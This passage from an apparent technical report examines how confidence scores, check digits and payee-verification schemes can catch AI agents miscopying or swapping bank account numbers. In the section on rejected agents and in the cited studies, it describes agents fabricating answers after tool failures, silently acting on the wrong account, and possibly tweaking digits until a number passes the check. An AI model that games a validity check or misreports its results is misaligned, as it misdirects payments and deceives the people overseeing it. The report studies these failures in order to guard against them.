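The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence in an output and *y* is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

A model's confidence can have a good ECE and Brier score and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model copies 1,000 account numbers, gets one wrong, and gives 99.9% confidence for every copy. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is about 0.001, but the wrong copy has the same confidence as the other 999. Confidence helps find errors only if wrong copies tend to get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right output has higher confidence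 than every wrong one.

It also matters whether the confidence refers to a token, a field or a whole document. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested models on extracting personal details from text. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents entirely right.

### From tokens to a whole identifier

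The most direct way to get a confidence for an identifier is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(identifier) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly this string if it drew each token at random according to its own probabilities. Another option is to use the lowest token probability. Many systems instead average the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean, the *n*-th root of the product for a string of *n* tokens.

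These methods can disagree. The table compares two 22-character IBANs, with one token per character.

| | One doubtful character | Slight doubt throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 21 at 0.999, one at 0.60 | all 22 at 0.97 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The minimum clearly picks out the IBAN with the doubtful character. The geometric mean is slightly higher for that IBAN than for the other, because its 21 confident characters offset the doubtful one. The product is low for both, because many small doubts add up to a large one. The product also falls with length. At 0.999 per character, it is 0.99 for an eight-digit account number and 0.55 for a 600-character key, so the two need different thresholds.

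### Miscopies as near-ties

Zhang and colleagues looked at what happens to these probabilities when a model miscopies. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and defined the source margin as

Δ = score of the correct next source token − score of the best alternative.

At a margin of zero, the source token and the most likely alternative are equally likely. At a margin of 5, the source token is about 148 times (*e*⁵) as likely as that alternative.

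In Qwen3-8B, correctly copied tokens typically had large positive margins, while errors had margins near zero. When the model changed a token in the middle of a passage, the correct token usually scored only slightly less than the one it wrote. For example, in the random key where a capital P became lower case, the margin for "IPv" was just below zero, and the model wrote "Ipv". When the model copied past the end of a passage, the next source token scored only slightly more than the token that should have followed.

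A payment system can calculate how far the token the model wrote is ahead of the runner-up, even if it can't calculate the source margin because it doesn't know which source token is correct. When the model has changed a character, this lead is at most the size of the source margin, because the correct token is at best the runner-up. If the correct token is behind by 0.2, the wrong token's probability is at most 55%, which would stand out in an IBAN whose other characters are all near 99.9%.

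This is the best evidence that confidence can reveal miscopies, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many errors an alarm set at a given margin would catch, or how many correct tokens would set it off. They did find that margins at errors inside a passage overlap with margins at the correct places to stop. Adding 1 to the margin of tokens that continued the source raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on random keys only from 67.2% to 71.2%, while a trained correction that also used the model's internal state raised it to 90.4%. The overlap should matter less for a British IBAN because its length is fixed.

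The margin analysis covers small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B). Researchers can run these on their own hardware and read every token's score, which commercial services generally don't provide. Stronger models make fewer copying errors, and the errors that remain may not be near-ties.

### Why a swap can look certain

Suppose an agent has to pay the British supplier but starts to write the Irish supplier's IBAN, IE64IRCE92050112345678. Once it has written "IE64", only one IBAN in the batch fits, so it can copy the rest with near-certainty. Any doubt about which supplier to pay should show up at the first letter, where the model chose "I" over "G". If the model gave "I" a probability of 0.55, both the product and the minimum of the probabilities would be low enough to raise an alarm.

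But the agent may have chosen the wrong supplier several steps earlier, much as agents in Zhao and colleagues' retail test picked a namesake's record. It may then copy that supplier's IBAN with a probability of 0.999 for every character. Those probabilities multiply to 0.98, the same as for a correct IBAN copied with the same certainty.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines a "value margin" that can be used to measure this kind of error. It is the score of the right value minus the score of the strongest rival value in the context, so a negative margin means that a wrong value scores higher than the right one. The margin could be strongly negative even when every character of the wrong number has a large lead over the alternatives once the model has started to write it.

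No study in this report measures token confidence in swapped account numbers, but research on factual questions offers indirect evidence. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined 500 sentence-long answers by Qwen3.5-9B. Uncertainty was near zero at most tokens and peaked where the model chose its answer. Right and wrong answers both had this peak, and its height overlapped too heavily between them to be a good guide to which answers were wrong.

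Yeom and colleagues also looked at errors where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but started to write a different one. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.31 in the smallest model and 0.57 in the largest, so larger models were more confident when they were wrong. Even so, a probability of 0.57 would stand out in an account number if the other characters were close to 1. Because the researchers selected errors where the right answer was still fairly probable, these figures can't show how often a model makes the wrong choice with high confidence.

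Tool calls give some evidence that a model's uncertainty appears where it makes a choice. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) found that models typically gave nearly every token in a call a probability close to 1, but the few exceptions included the tokens associated with the error. In one call, Qwen2.5-7B added an unwanted argument, year=1882, and its uncertainty appeared at the word "year", which began the argument.

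A model can state high confidence even when it has swapped one value for another. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked to name the customer billed on a payment document. It named the paying company, GMMB Inc, with 98.8% confidence. The right answer was Katz Media Group, which Qwen3.6-27B gave with 95.0% confidence. On another document, Gemini mistook the print date in the footer for the issue date and stated 99.5% confidence. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate confident errors, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

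### Confidence in tool calls

Ye and colleagues tested how well various scores separated right function calls from wrong ones, using eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public benchmark mostly in Python. On the four main tasks combined, the product of the token probabilities did best, with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the minimum token probability and 0.68 for asking the model whether its call was correct.

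The minimum was better calibrated: its error on a smoothed version of ECE was 0.075, compared with 0.147 for the product. Counting only tokens that reflect a real choice, such as argument values, and ignoring required punctuation reduced the errors to 0.053 and 0.091. This hardly changed how well the scores ranked right calls above wrong ones.

Holding back the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy on the simplest task from about 92% to 96%. For every 100 calls, the 30 held back included about five of the eight wrong ones. On the hardest of the four tasks, accuracy rose from 79% to 86%, and the held-back calls included about 11 of the 21 wrong ones. The errors included wrong functions and missing arguments as well as wrong values, so these rates may not apply to miscopied identifiers.

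Tools can also affect how confident an agent sounds. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. It attributes the difference to search results being noisy and programs giving definite feedback. An agent that takes bank details from a pile of emails may be closer to the web search case.

### Confidence in fields extracted from documents

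Reading an invoice is closer to the payment task. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o extract fields such as addresses, dates and tax numbers from real business invoices. The model got about 27% of the 267 test fields wrong. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, compared three common confidence signals with a classifier trained on 40 signals from the model and the document.

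| Confidence signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Trained classifier | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| Trained classifier, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

*Results on invoice fields, from Kumar.*

A system that ignored the document and gave every field a confidence of 73.4%, the overall accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.195. The average token probability and the model's stated confidence both scored worse.

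Averaging may partly explain why token probabilities were a weak signal. A classifier trained on more detailed token statistics, including the minimum, reached an AUROC of 0.880. It was also given the field type and two readings of the invoice, so the comparison isn't exact. A classifier that relied on how clearly text-recognition software could read the page did slightly better, at 0.896. If a smudged 3 looks like an 8, the model may copy it as an 8 with high confidence.

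When the full classifier sent the least certain 20% of fields to a person, 99.1% of the remaining fields were correct, a large improvement. But that figure comes from only about two errors in 214 fields, so the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, far above the 0.1% in the earlier payment example.

Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC found that confidence signals were also weak in two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.6-27B. They tested the models with reasoning turned off on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. A system using stated confidence could automatically approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields while keeping errors among the approved fields at or below 10%.

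The paper's system combined the model's answer with evidence from the page, such as where the value appeared, and compared it with a second model's answer. It could approve 49% to 72% of fields at the same error limit. It gave the GMMB answer a score of only 0.145 because the name was in the letterhead, where the billed customer rarely appears. This approach seems better than token confidence at catching some swaps, but an error limit of 10% is much too loose for payments.

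### Agreement between repeated runs

Another way to look for doubt is to run the model several times and compare the results. The temperature must be above zero, or the runs will nearly always give the same answer. Repeated runs can catch near-ties between digits. If a wrong digit has a probability of 55%, the chance that five independent runs all produce it is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. But if the wrong digit has a probability of 99%, all five runs will produce it about 95% of the time.

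Jin and colleagues found that agreement between five runs separated right fields from wrong ones no better than a single stated confidence, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. Many of the errors were systematic, so the model gave the same wrong value every time. Ye and colleagues found similar results with tool calls. A measure based on ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the product of token probabilities from one sample. In the wrong call they analysed, the samples differed only in ways that didn't affect the meaning, such as the style of quotation mark. With 30 samples, or a higher temperature, an improved version of the measure roughly matched the token probabilities on the main tasks, but it needed many times the computation.

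*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the same weakness on question-answering tests. Agreement between runs was positively correlated with correctness in all 12 comparisons, but the correlation was never above 0.6. In one set of results for GPT-4.1, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the runs agreed. That error rate doesn't carry over to copying a visible account number, which is much easier than answering such questions. But agreement may be just as uninformative when the model has picked the wrong supplier.

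### Which models hide their token probabilities?

Many of the strongest models don't let users see token probabilities. According to Goh and Mueller, Anthropic's models do not provide them, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not when the researchers ran their tests. GPT-4o did, so Kumar could use them. Anyone who runs an open model can read them directly, though the largest ones need expensive hardware.

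A firm without access to token probabilities can ask the model how confident it is, compare repeated runs, or have another model check the output. Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, a company that offers such checks, used GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. It found wrong fields more reliably when it judged each field in a separate call than when it judged them all at once. Combining five differently worded calls worked better than either. A checker that is given the invoice could catch a miscopied IBAN even if the first model gave it high confidence. But ordinary code can compare two strings more reliably, if the right number on the invoice has already been identified.

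### Setting a review threshold

A firm that has a confidence score must choose the score below which a person checks the payment. A higher threshold catches more errors but also stops more correct payments. When errors are rare, nearly all the payments it stops are correct.

Suppose an agent copies 100,000 account numbers and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. The table shows what a reviewer would face with an AUROC of 0.76, the value for Ye and colleagues' tool calls, or 0.93, the value for Kumar's classifier.

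| Correct copies flagged | False alarms | Errors caught at AUROC 0.76 | Errors caught at AUROC 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9 | 41 |
| 10% | 9,990 | 39 | 79 |
| 30% | 29,970 | 68 | 94 |

*Calculated on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong copies follow bell curves of equal width.*

When set to flag 1% of correct copies, even the better detector misses 59 of the 100 errors and raises about 24 false alarms for each one it catches. At 10%, it misses 21 errors but raises about 126 false alarms for each one it catches. These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error in the flagged payments, which is unlikely after a hundred false alarms in a row.

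A small firm could still find this workload acceptable. At this error rate, the firm that makes 2,600 payments a year would expect 2.6 of them to have wrong account numbers. With the better detector at the 10% setting, it would review about five payments a week and catch about two of the 2.6 errors each year.

In principle, a firm can use calibrated confidence scores to set its review threshold by cost. If a review costs £2 and a misdirected payment loses the full £1,840, the firm should review any payment whose chance of error exceeds 2/1,840, or about 0.11%, which means any payment with a confidence below 99.89%. None of the signals in these studies is nearly precise enough for this. Even Kumar's recalibrated classifier had an average calibration error of 3.4 percentage points, about 30 times the 0.11% threshold.

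Recalibrating the score on the firm's own payments would help only if the firm had enough errors to learn from. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need about 100,000 checked copies to collect 100 wrong ones. The firm could create test errors by altering digits in correct copies, but those wouldn't show how confident the model is when it makes its own mistakes.

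## What do check digits catch, and what do they miss?

A check digit is calculated from the rest of the identifier, so it usually no longer matches after a copying error. A program can then reject the identifier without access to the invoice or the model's probabilities. Unlike a confidence score, the test needs no threshold, and it never rejects a correct copy of a valid number.

### Testing the IBAN on the invoice

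To test the supplier's IBAN, GB82WEST12345698765432, whose check digits are 82, a program takes four steps:

1. Confirm that the length is right for the country, which is 22 characters for Britain.
2. Move the first four characters to the end, giving WEST12345698765432GB82.
3. Turn each letter into a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The result is 3214282912345698765432161182.
4. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1.

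You can divide by 97 in steps. The first nine digits, 321428291, leave a remainder of 70. Putting 70 in front of the next seven digits gives 702345698, which leaves 29. Putting 29 in front of the next seven gives 297654321, which leaves 24. Putting 24 in front of the last five gives 2461182, which leaves 1, so the IBAN passes.

Now suppose the agent writes the last digit of the account number as 1 instead of 2. The third piece becomes 297654311, which leaves 14. The last piece becomes 1461182, which leaves 71, so the IBAN fails the check.

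Apart from the length, the whole test fits into a few lines of Python:

```
def iban_ok(s):
    s = s.replace(" ", "").upper()
    s = s[4:] + s[:4]
    n = int("".join(str(int(c, 36)) for c in s))
    return n % 97 == 1
```

### Why no one-digit error gets through

If a digit changes by *d*, and it stands *k* places from the right-hand end of the long number, the number changes by

*d* × 10^*k*.

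The remainder stays at 1 only if 97 divides this change. But 97 is prime, it doesn't divide 10, and *d* is between 1 and 9 in size, so 97 can't divide the change. Every one-digit error therefore fails the test.

If two adjacent digits *a* and *b* change places, 10*a* + *b* becomes 10*b* + *a*, and the number changes by

9(*a* − *b*) × 10^*k*.

The test catches a swap of two different adjacent digits, *a* and *b*, because 9(*a* − *b*) is nonzero and at most 81 in size, so 97 can't divide it. The test also catches swaps of different digits further apart. The 9 then becomes 99, 999 or a longer row of nines, and 97 doesn't divide any such row with fewer than 96 digits.

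An identifier with two wrong digits can still pass the check, but it rarely does when those digits are adjacent. There are 8,100 ways to change both digits of an adjacent pair, and only six pass. These change 00, 01 and 02 to 97, 98 and 99 respectively, or the reverse.

The IBAN test isn't guaranteed to catch a badly garbled number. The remainder could be any of 97 values, all about equally likely, so about one in 97 garbled numbers passes. In the earlier example of 50 invoices and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one miscopied account number was 4.9%. If the miscopies were random, the chance that at least one number was miscopied and still passed the test would be about 0.05%.

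### Schemes with a single check digit

Payment cards use the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds all the resulting digits to the ones it didn't double. The total must be a multiple of 10. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes software that replaces personal data with realistic fakes, gives the example 4532 0151 1283 0366. The doubled digits add up to 27 and the others to 23, so the total is 50 and the number passes.

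Luhn catches every one-digit error, because no two digits give the same result when doubled in this way. The only swap of adjacent digits it misses is a swap of 0 and 9. Doubling a 9 gives 18, which becomes 9 again, and doubling a 0 gives 0, so each contributes the same amount in either place. Luhn also misses every swap of two digits that have one digit between them, because the formula treats both places alike.

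American bank routing numbers have nine digits. The test multiplies them in order by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1, and the sum of the results must again be a multiple of 10. Neighbouring multipliers differ by an even number, so the test misses a swap of two neighbouring digits that differ by 5, such as 16 for 61. It also misses some errors that replace one repeated pair of digits with another. For example, 021000021 and 021110021 both pass, because the two extra 1s add 3 + 7 = 10 to the sum.

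*Error Detecting Decimal Codes* (Verhoeff, 1969) introduced a decimal check digit that catches all one-digit errors and all adjacent exchanges, which some authors in the 1960s thought they had proved impossible. Ordinary addition gives the same total in any order, which makes exchanges hard to catch, so Verhoeff replaced it with the symmetries of a regular pentagon, which has five rotations and five reflections, one for each digit. Rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating, so the order of the digits affects the outcome. A program looks up the results in small tables. For example, the check digit for 236 is 3, which makes 2363. In 2004, H. Michael Damm published a scheme with the same two guarantees that needs only one table.

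| Scheme | Adjacent exchanges missed | Random strings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| IBAN | None | 1 in 97 |
| Luhn | 09 and 90 | 1 in 10 |
| US routing number | Digits that differ by 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Verhoeff, Damm | None | 1 in 10 |

*All of these schemes catch every one-digit error.*

### Wallet addresses

An Ethereum address is 40 hexadecimal characters long and originally had no built-in check. Fourmilab (2021) suggests that the designers expected people to use an encoded form or a name instead. Wallets and their owners used the raw addresses anyway.

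*ERC-55* (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016) added a check to Ethereum addresses without making them longer. It uses the case of the letters, which previously had no meaning. A program computes a hash of the lower-case address, a scrambled number that changes completely if any character changes. It then capitalises each letter for which the hash digit in the same position is 8 or higher. A miscopied character changes the hash, and with it the expected pattern of capitals.

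On average, 15 of an address's 40 characters are letters. Buterin and Van de Sande put the chance that a mistyped address passes at 0.0247%, or about 1 in 4,000. Each character has a 10/16 chance of being a digit, which has no case to check, and a 6/16 chance of being a letter, whose case is right half the time by luck. Each character therefore has a 13/16 chance of passing, and the chance that all 40 pass is (13/16)^40, or 0.0247%.

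The protection varies a lot between addresses. One of the proposal's test addresses has 18 letters, so a miscopy that replaces one digit with another would pass about once in 262,000 times. Another, 0x52908400098527886E0F7030069857D2E4169EE7, has only six letters, so the same kind of error would pass about once in 64 times.

The pattern of capital letters in an Ethereum address serves as its check, so writing the address in lower case removes the check. Software still has to accept the older style, and according to *Ethereum EIP-55 Checksum Explained*, it does not check addresses entirely in lower case or entirely in capitals. The six letters in the address above all happen to be capitals, so under that rule software would not check it.

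An agent or its harness can easily make this mistake, since programmers often convert strings to lower case before comparing them. Restoring the capitals afterwards doesn't help, because the published function computes the right pattern for whatever address it receives, so a miscopied address would pass the check. A payment tool should require the mixed-case form and test it before any conversion.

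Bitcoin's Base58Check format has a much stronger check. It uses the first four bytes of a hash (*Retrofitting error detection*, 2025), which have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random error would pass about one time in 4.3 billion.

An address can also pass the check but belong to the wrong network. In *ERC-1191*, Rizzo (2018) proposed including the network's number in the Ethereum check, so that a wallet could warn someone about to send real money to an address from a test network.

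### Identifiers that have no check

Random UUIDs have no check digit. Apart from a few fixed bits that mark the format, every character is random, so a UUID with one wrong character usually still looks valid. Many order numbers, invoice numbers and internal customer numbers have no check either.

Whether that matters depends on how many of the possible numbers are in use. Verhoeff separates errors that produce another customer's number from errors that produce a number nobody has, which a database lookup catches. So few of the possible random UUIDs are in use that a miscopied one will almost certainly match nothing, and the error will be visible as long as the tool reports a missing record.

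Verhoeff's example is a system with 600,000 customers and seven-digit numbers. If it assigns the numbers from 0000000 to 0599999 in order, an error in any of the last five digits always produces another customer's number. If it instead assigns numbers at random from all ten million, about 94% of wrong numbers belong to nobody. A firm that can't add a check digit to its record numbers could get much of the benefit by assigning them at random.

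### Do models make the errors these schemes were designed for?

Verhoeff chose his requirements by studying human mistakes. His main sample contained 22,733 pairs of correct and incorrect numbers, and in 12,112 of them both numbers had six digits.

| Error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One digit wrong | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Two adjacent digits exchanged | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Other errors in two digits | 633 | 5.2% |
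| Three or more digits wrong | 668 | 5.5% |

*Errors in six-digit numbers, from Verhoeff.*

In another 5,342 pairs the two numbers had different lengths, and in 2,343 of those one digit had been left out. Checking for a fixed length, like that of a British IBAN, catches all of these errors.

Some of the patterns look specific to humans. People got the last digit wrong almost four times as often as the first, possibly because they had to remember it longest. They also confused pairs like 50 and 15, which sound alike in both Dutch and English, but rarely confused 80 and 18, which sound different in Dutch (*tachtig* and *achttien*).

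A language model copying typed text doesn't press keys or have to remember digits, so its errors may differ from those people make. The nearest published breakdown of model errors comes from *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), in which agents answered questions from scanned financial records. More than a quarter of their wrong numbers were off by one digit. Misread digits caused 36% of failures, and the usual confusion was between 8 and 6 or 9. When the people in Verhoeff's sample got an 8 wrong, they wrote 3 or 0 more often than 6 or 9. But the agents were reading images, some of them very blurry, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models copy an IBAN from text.

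There are only scattered examples of errors in plain copying. Hoang's travel agent changed BR62 to BR68, an error any check digit would catch. Dexter's engineers saw UUIDs with two characters swapped. The theory of copying suggests that models would also make errors people seldom make, such as getting a whole three-digit token wrong, or joining the start of one supplier's number to the end of another's.

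The advertised detection rates depend on this mix of errors. Luhn would catch about 98% of Verhoeff's six-digit errors, assuming the errors fall evenly across the digits and one in ten of the irregular errors passes. If a model replaced one three-digit token with another at random, Luhn would catch only about 90%, while the IBAN test would still catch about 99%. Luhn's rate could be closer to 98% if wrong tokens tend to differ from the right ones in a single digit. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do, so the rate for random strings is the safer assumption for a model's copying errors.

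### Swaps and invented numbers

Check digits don't catch swaps, in which an agent uses another supplier's IBAN, because that IBAN is also valid. In the namesake test by Zhao and colleagues, each of 13 agents silently changed the wrong account in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations. To catch a swap, a tool needs other evidence, such as the payee's name.

Verhoeff had already noticed the problem in people, and called such errors "immune". A check digit can't catch them, because a wrong number copied correctly still has a valid check digit. He imagined a system with 100 errors a day, 50 of them immune. One check digit would leave 55 errors undetected, and a second would reduce that only to 50.5, which may not be worth the extra digit.

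In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, the IBAN test would miss all five expected swaps. Of the four invented numbers, it would catch only those with invalid check digits.

*Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describes an older kind of network that learned to generate 11-digit personal identification numbers, which begin with a date of birth and end in two check digits. Nearly all of the 20,772 different numbers it produced contained a possible date, but only 169 (0.8%) had valid check digits, about what random guessing would give.

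Language models have the same weakness when they write codes from memory. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Schindler describes writing a tool to find mistyped ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The tool also found passages written by language models, because the models often got the check digit wrong.

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms whose codes end in a Verhoeff check digit. When the models worked from memory, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes they produced in each test didn't exist.

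Based on the paper's tables, 96% to 99% of the nonexistent codes broke the format rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. (The paper's conclusion gives about a third, which doesn't fit those tables.) If the models had picked check digits at random, up to 10% of the nonexistent codes should have passed. The lower pass rate may mean that the models often got a real code almost right, since Verhoeff's scheme catches every one-digit error.

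In another condition, a search supplied five candidate codes for each term and the model only had to write out one of them, which is close to a copying test. GPT-5.2 wrote no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models wrote one each, or about 1 in 30,000. Both bad codes broke the format rules, so a program would have caught them. These counts don't include cases where the model picked the wrong candidate.

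### Can a model compute a check digit?

These failures show that models often don't compute the check digit, but they don't show that models can't. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference by proving that checksums of the Luhn type are very hard for a network to learn from examples by the usual training method. Every digit affects the result, so a network that has learned the contribution of 15 of the 16 digits still can't predict whether a number is valid. Training therefore gives it almost no signal that it is getting closer.

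A model given the rule doesn't have to learn it from examples. The same researchers invented ten check-digit schemes with random multipliers and tables, and gave each one to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. The model had to write a program that set a small network's weights so that the network carried out the scheme. All ten networks were exact on the first attempt.

Current models can also do long arithmetic unaided. *LLM Mental Math* reports an informal test from June 2026 in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. In a test a year earlier, no model solved the nine-digit problem. Neither test included finding the remainder of an IBAN, but dividing a 28-digit number by 97 in short pieces is easier than multiplying two nine-digit numbers.

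So a capable model that tries to make an invented IBAN look right could give it valid check digits. Ordinary software does this routinely, and *SurrogateShield* computes the check digit of its fake routing numbers so that they pass any format test. A model could also recall a complete number from its training data, such as the IBAN in this example, which is fictitious but widely published and has valid check digits.

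A tool therefore also needs to look the identifier up where it can. *OpenCitations Meta* (2023), a database of scholarly publications, uses a formula to test the check digit in ORCIDs, the numbers that identify researchers. It also queries the registry to confirm that the number exists, because an ORCID with a correct check digit may not have been assigned to anyone.

### Why the check belongs in the tool

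Checking each IBAN in the payment tool's code is more reliable than telling the agent to do it. The agent might skip the check, make an arithmetic mistake, or check the IBAN on the invoice and then write a different one into the tool call. The code runs every time and tests the string that the tool is about to send. It should run after any software that might reformat the argument, because that software can introduce errors. Ethereum addresses are an exception, because they must be checked before any change of case.

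Testing the IBAN on the invoice also helps. If it passes and the agent's copy fails, the agent made the error. If the IBAN on the invoice fails too, the supplier mistyped it or the scanning software misread it, and copying it again won't help.

### When a rejected agent tries again

After a rejection, the agent should go back to the invoice. It could instead change digits until the number passes, much as an agent that reads "order not found" might try a similar order number.

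Take the miscopied IBAN that ends in 31 instead of 32. It has 16 digits, so there are 144 ways to change one of them, and three of those changes make it pass:

- **GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32** is the correct IBAN.
- **GB12 WEST 1234 5698 7654 31** keeps the wrong account number and changes a check digit to fit.
- **GB82 WEST 1236 5698 7654 31** keeps the wrong account number and changes the sort code as well.

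Check digits protect card numbers less well than IBANs. If a 16-digit card number has one wrong digit, changing any one of its digits can make it pass the Luhn test, but only one of those 16 changes restores the original number. Ten random attempts have about a 65% chance of getting past Luhn, compared with about 10% for the IBAN test.

Verhoeff noted that a code that corrects errors automatically is built to repair one kind of error, and may change a number containing another kind into a different wrong number.

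How often agents do this is unknown. The closest evidence is *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which studied agents with faulty tools. When a tool returned damaged data that looked normal, most agents accepted it. In the runs where they repeated the call at most once, 27.8% ended in a fabricated answer. The rate was between 11% and 15% when the tool openly refused access, so a clear refusal seems to help.

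The wording of the rejection probably matters too. If the message is "check digits should be 12", the agent can make the wrong account number pass by changing the check digits. It is safer to report only that the IBAN is invalid and must be copied again from the invoice. The tool can also allow the agent one more attempt and, if that fails, hold the payment and show a person the invoice with both rejected strings.

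## How does payee verification work, and can an agent rely on it?

Check digits can show that an account number is well formed, but not whose account it is. Payee verification partly solves this problem by having the payer's bank ask the payee's bank, before money moves, whether the name on the payment matches the account holder's. If an agent put the Irish supplier's IBAN into the British supplier's payment, the names would not match.

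How much the payee check helps an agent depends mostly on where the name comes from. Banks designed the check for people, who usually know whom they mean to pay. An agent may have taken the name and the account number from the same document, or picked the wrong supplier before it read either. In both cases the name and number can match even though the payee is wrong.

### Why banks ignored the name for so long

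For a long time, most banks didn't compare the payee's name with the account number, though customers could easily assume they did because transfer forms usually ask for both. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, the French payment security observatory, repeats earlier advice that banks without a name check should tell customers that the name box is only there to help them keep track of their own transfers.

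Computers can match account numbers more easily than names. If the British supplier is called Harbour Print Ltd, customers might write "Harbour Print", "HARBOUR PRINT LIMITED" or "Harbor Print", but its account number has only one correct form. The payer's bank also doesn't know who holds an account at another bank, so to check the name it would have to ask that bank before every payment.

The law supported this practice. Under the British Payment Services Regulations, a payment that follows the account number counts as correct even if the name is wrong. In the United States, section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state laws on bank transfers, generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows that the name belongs to someone else.

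A wrong account number is more dangerous in an instant payment, because there is almost no time to stop the transfer. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 gives the payee's bank 10 seconds to make the money available, and it also requires a name check. In France, according to OSMP, fraud accounted for €41 of every €100,000 sent by instant transfer in 2025, compared with about €1.50 for transfers of all kinds. The figure for all transfers includes very large ones, which pull the average down.

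### What the banks send each other

The British check, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2020. To pay Harbour Print, a customer enters the name, sort code and account number, and says whether the account belongs to a business or a person. The customer's bank sends these details to Harbour Print's bank, which compares them with its records and replies. The customer sees the result before deciding whether to pay.

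If the customer types 98765431 instead of 98765432, and the wrong number belongs to a stranger, the reply is "no match" and doesn't reveal the stranger's name. If the number is right but the customer writes "Harbor Print", the reply is "close match" and includes the correct name. Sometimes the other bank can't answer. A check like this would probably have warned the solicitor who sent Peter Teich's inheritance to a stranger's account.

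The EU's version is called Verification of Payee. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027. It covers both ordinary and instant transfers, as Siebrecht points out in a legal summary. PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)* lists banks, payment institutions and e-money institutions among the providers that must offer it. In April 2026, 2,768 providers belonged to the scheme for exchanging verification requests, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). All but 25 were in the euro area.

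The regulation requires the check to be free and to happen after the payer enters the payee's details but before the payer can authorise the transfer. The requirement applies to every "payment initiation channel", which the regulation defines as any method, device or procedure for placing an order. That definition seems broad enough to include an agent that places orders through a bank's programming interface.

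The procedure resembles the British one. The payee's provider compares the details immediately and sends back the result, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, runs a service that carries these requests and promises an answer in less than five seconds.

| Answer | What the payer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account |
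| Close match | The name that the payee's bank has on file |
| No match | The money might reach an account that the intended payee doesn't hold |
| Not applicable | The bank could not make the comparison |

*The four answers in the EU scheme, from the Euro Banking Association and Latvijas Banka.*

### When does a name count as the same?

For a company, the regulation accepts either the legal name or the commercial name. The payee's bank has to decide how much variation to allow. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) treats names that differ in punctuation, word order or legal form as close matches. The legal form is the part of the name that shows what kind of company it is, such as "GmbH" in Germany or "sp. z o.o." in Poland.

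Correct payments can fail the comparison because of typing errors, special characters, joint accounts, or people going by a different name from their official one, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee*. In an article also called *Verification of Payee*, from the French bank Natixis, Cazenave and Hollette describe payers who copied a company's name from an official bank document and still didn't get a full match, because the company register gave a different name.

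An agent can therefore copy the name on an invoice exactly and still get a warning even though the account is right, so copying more carefully won't fix the problem.

### Who bears the loss after a warning?

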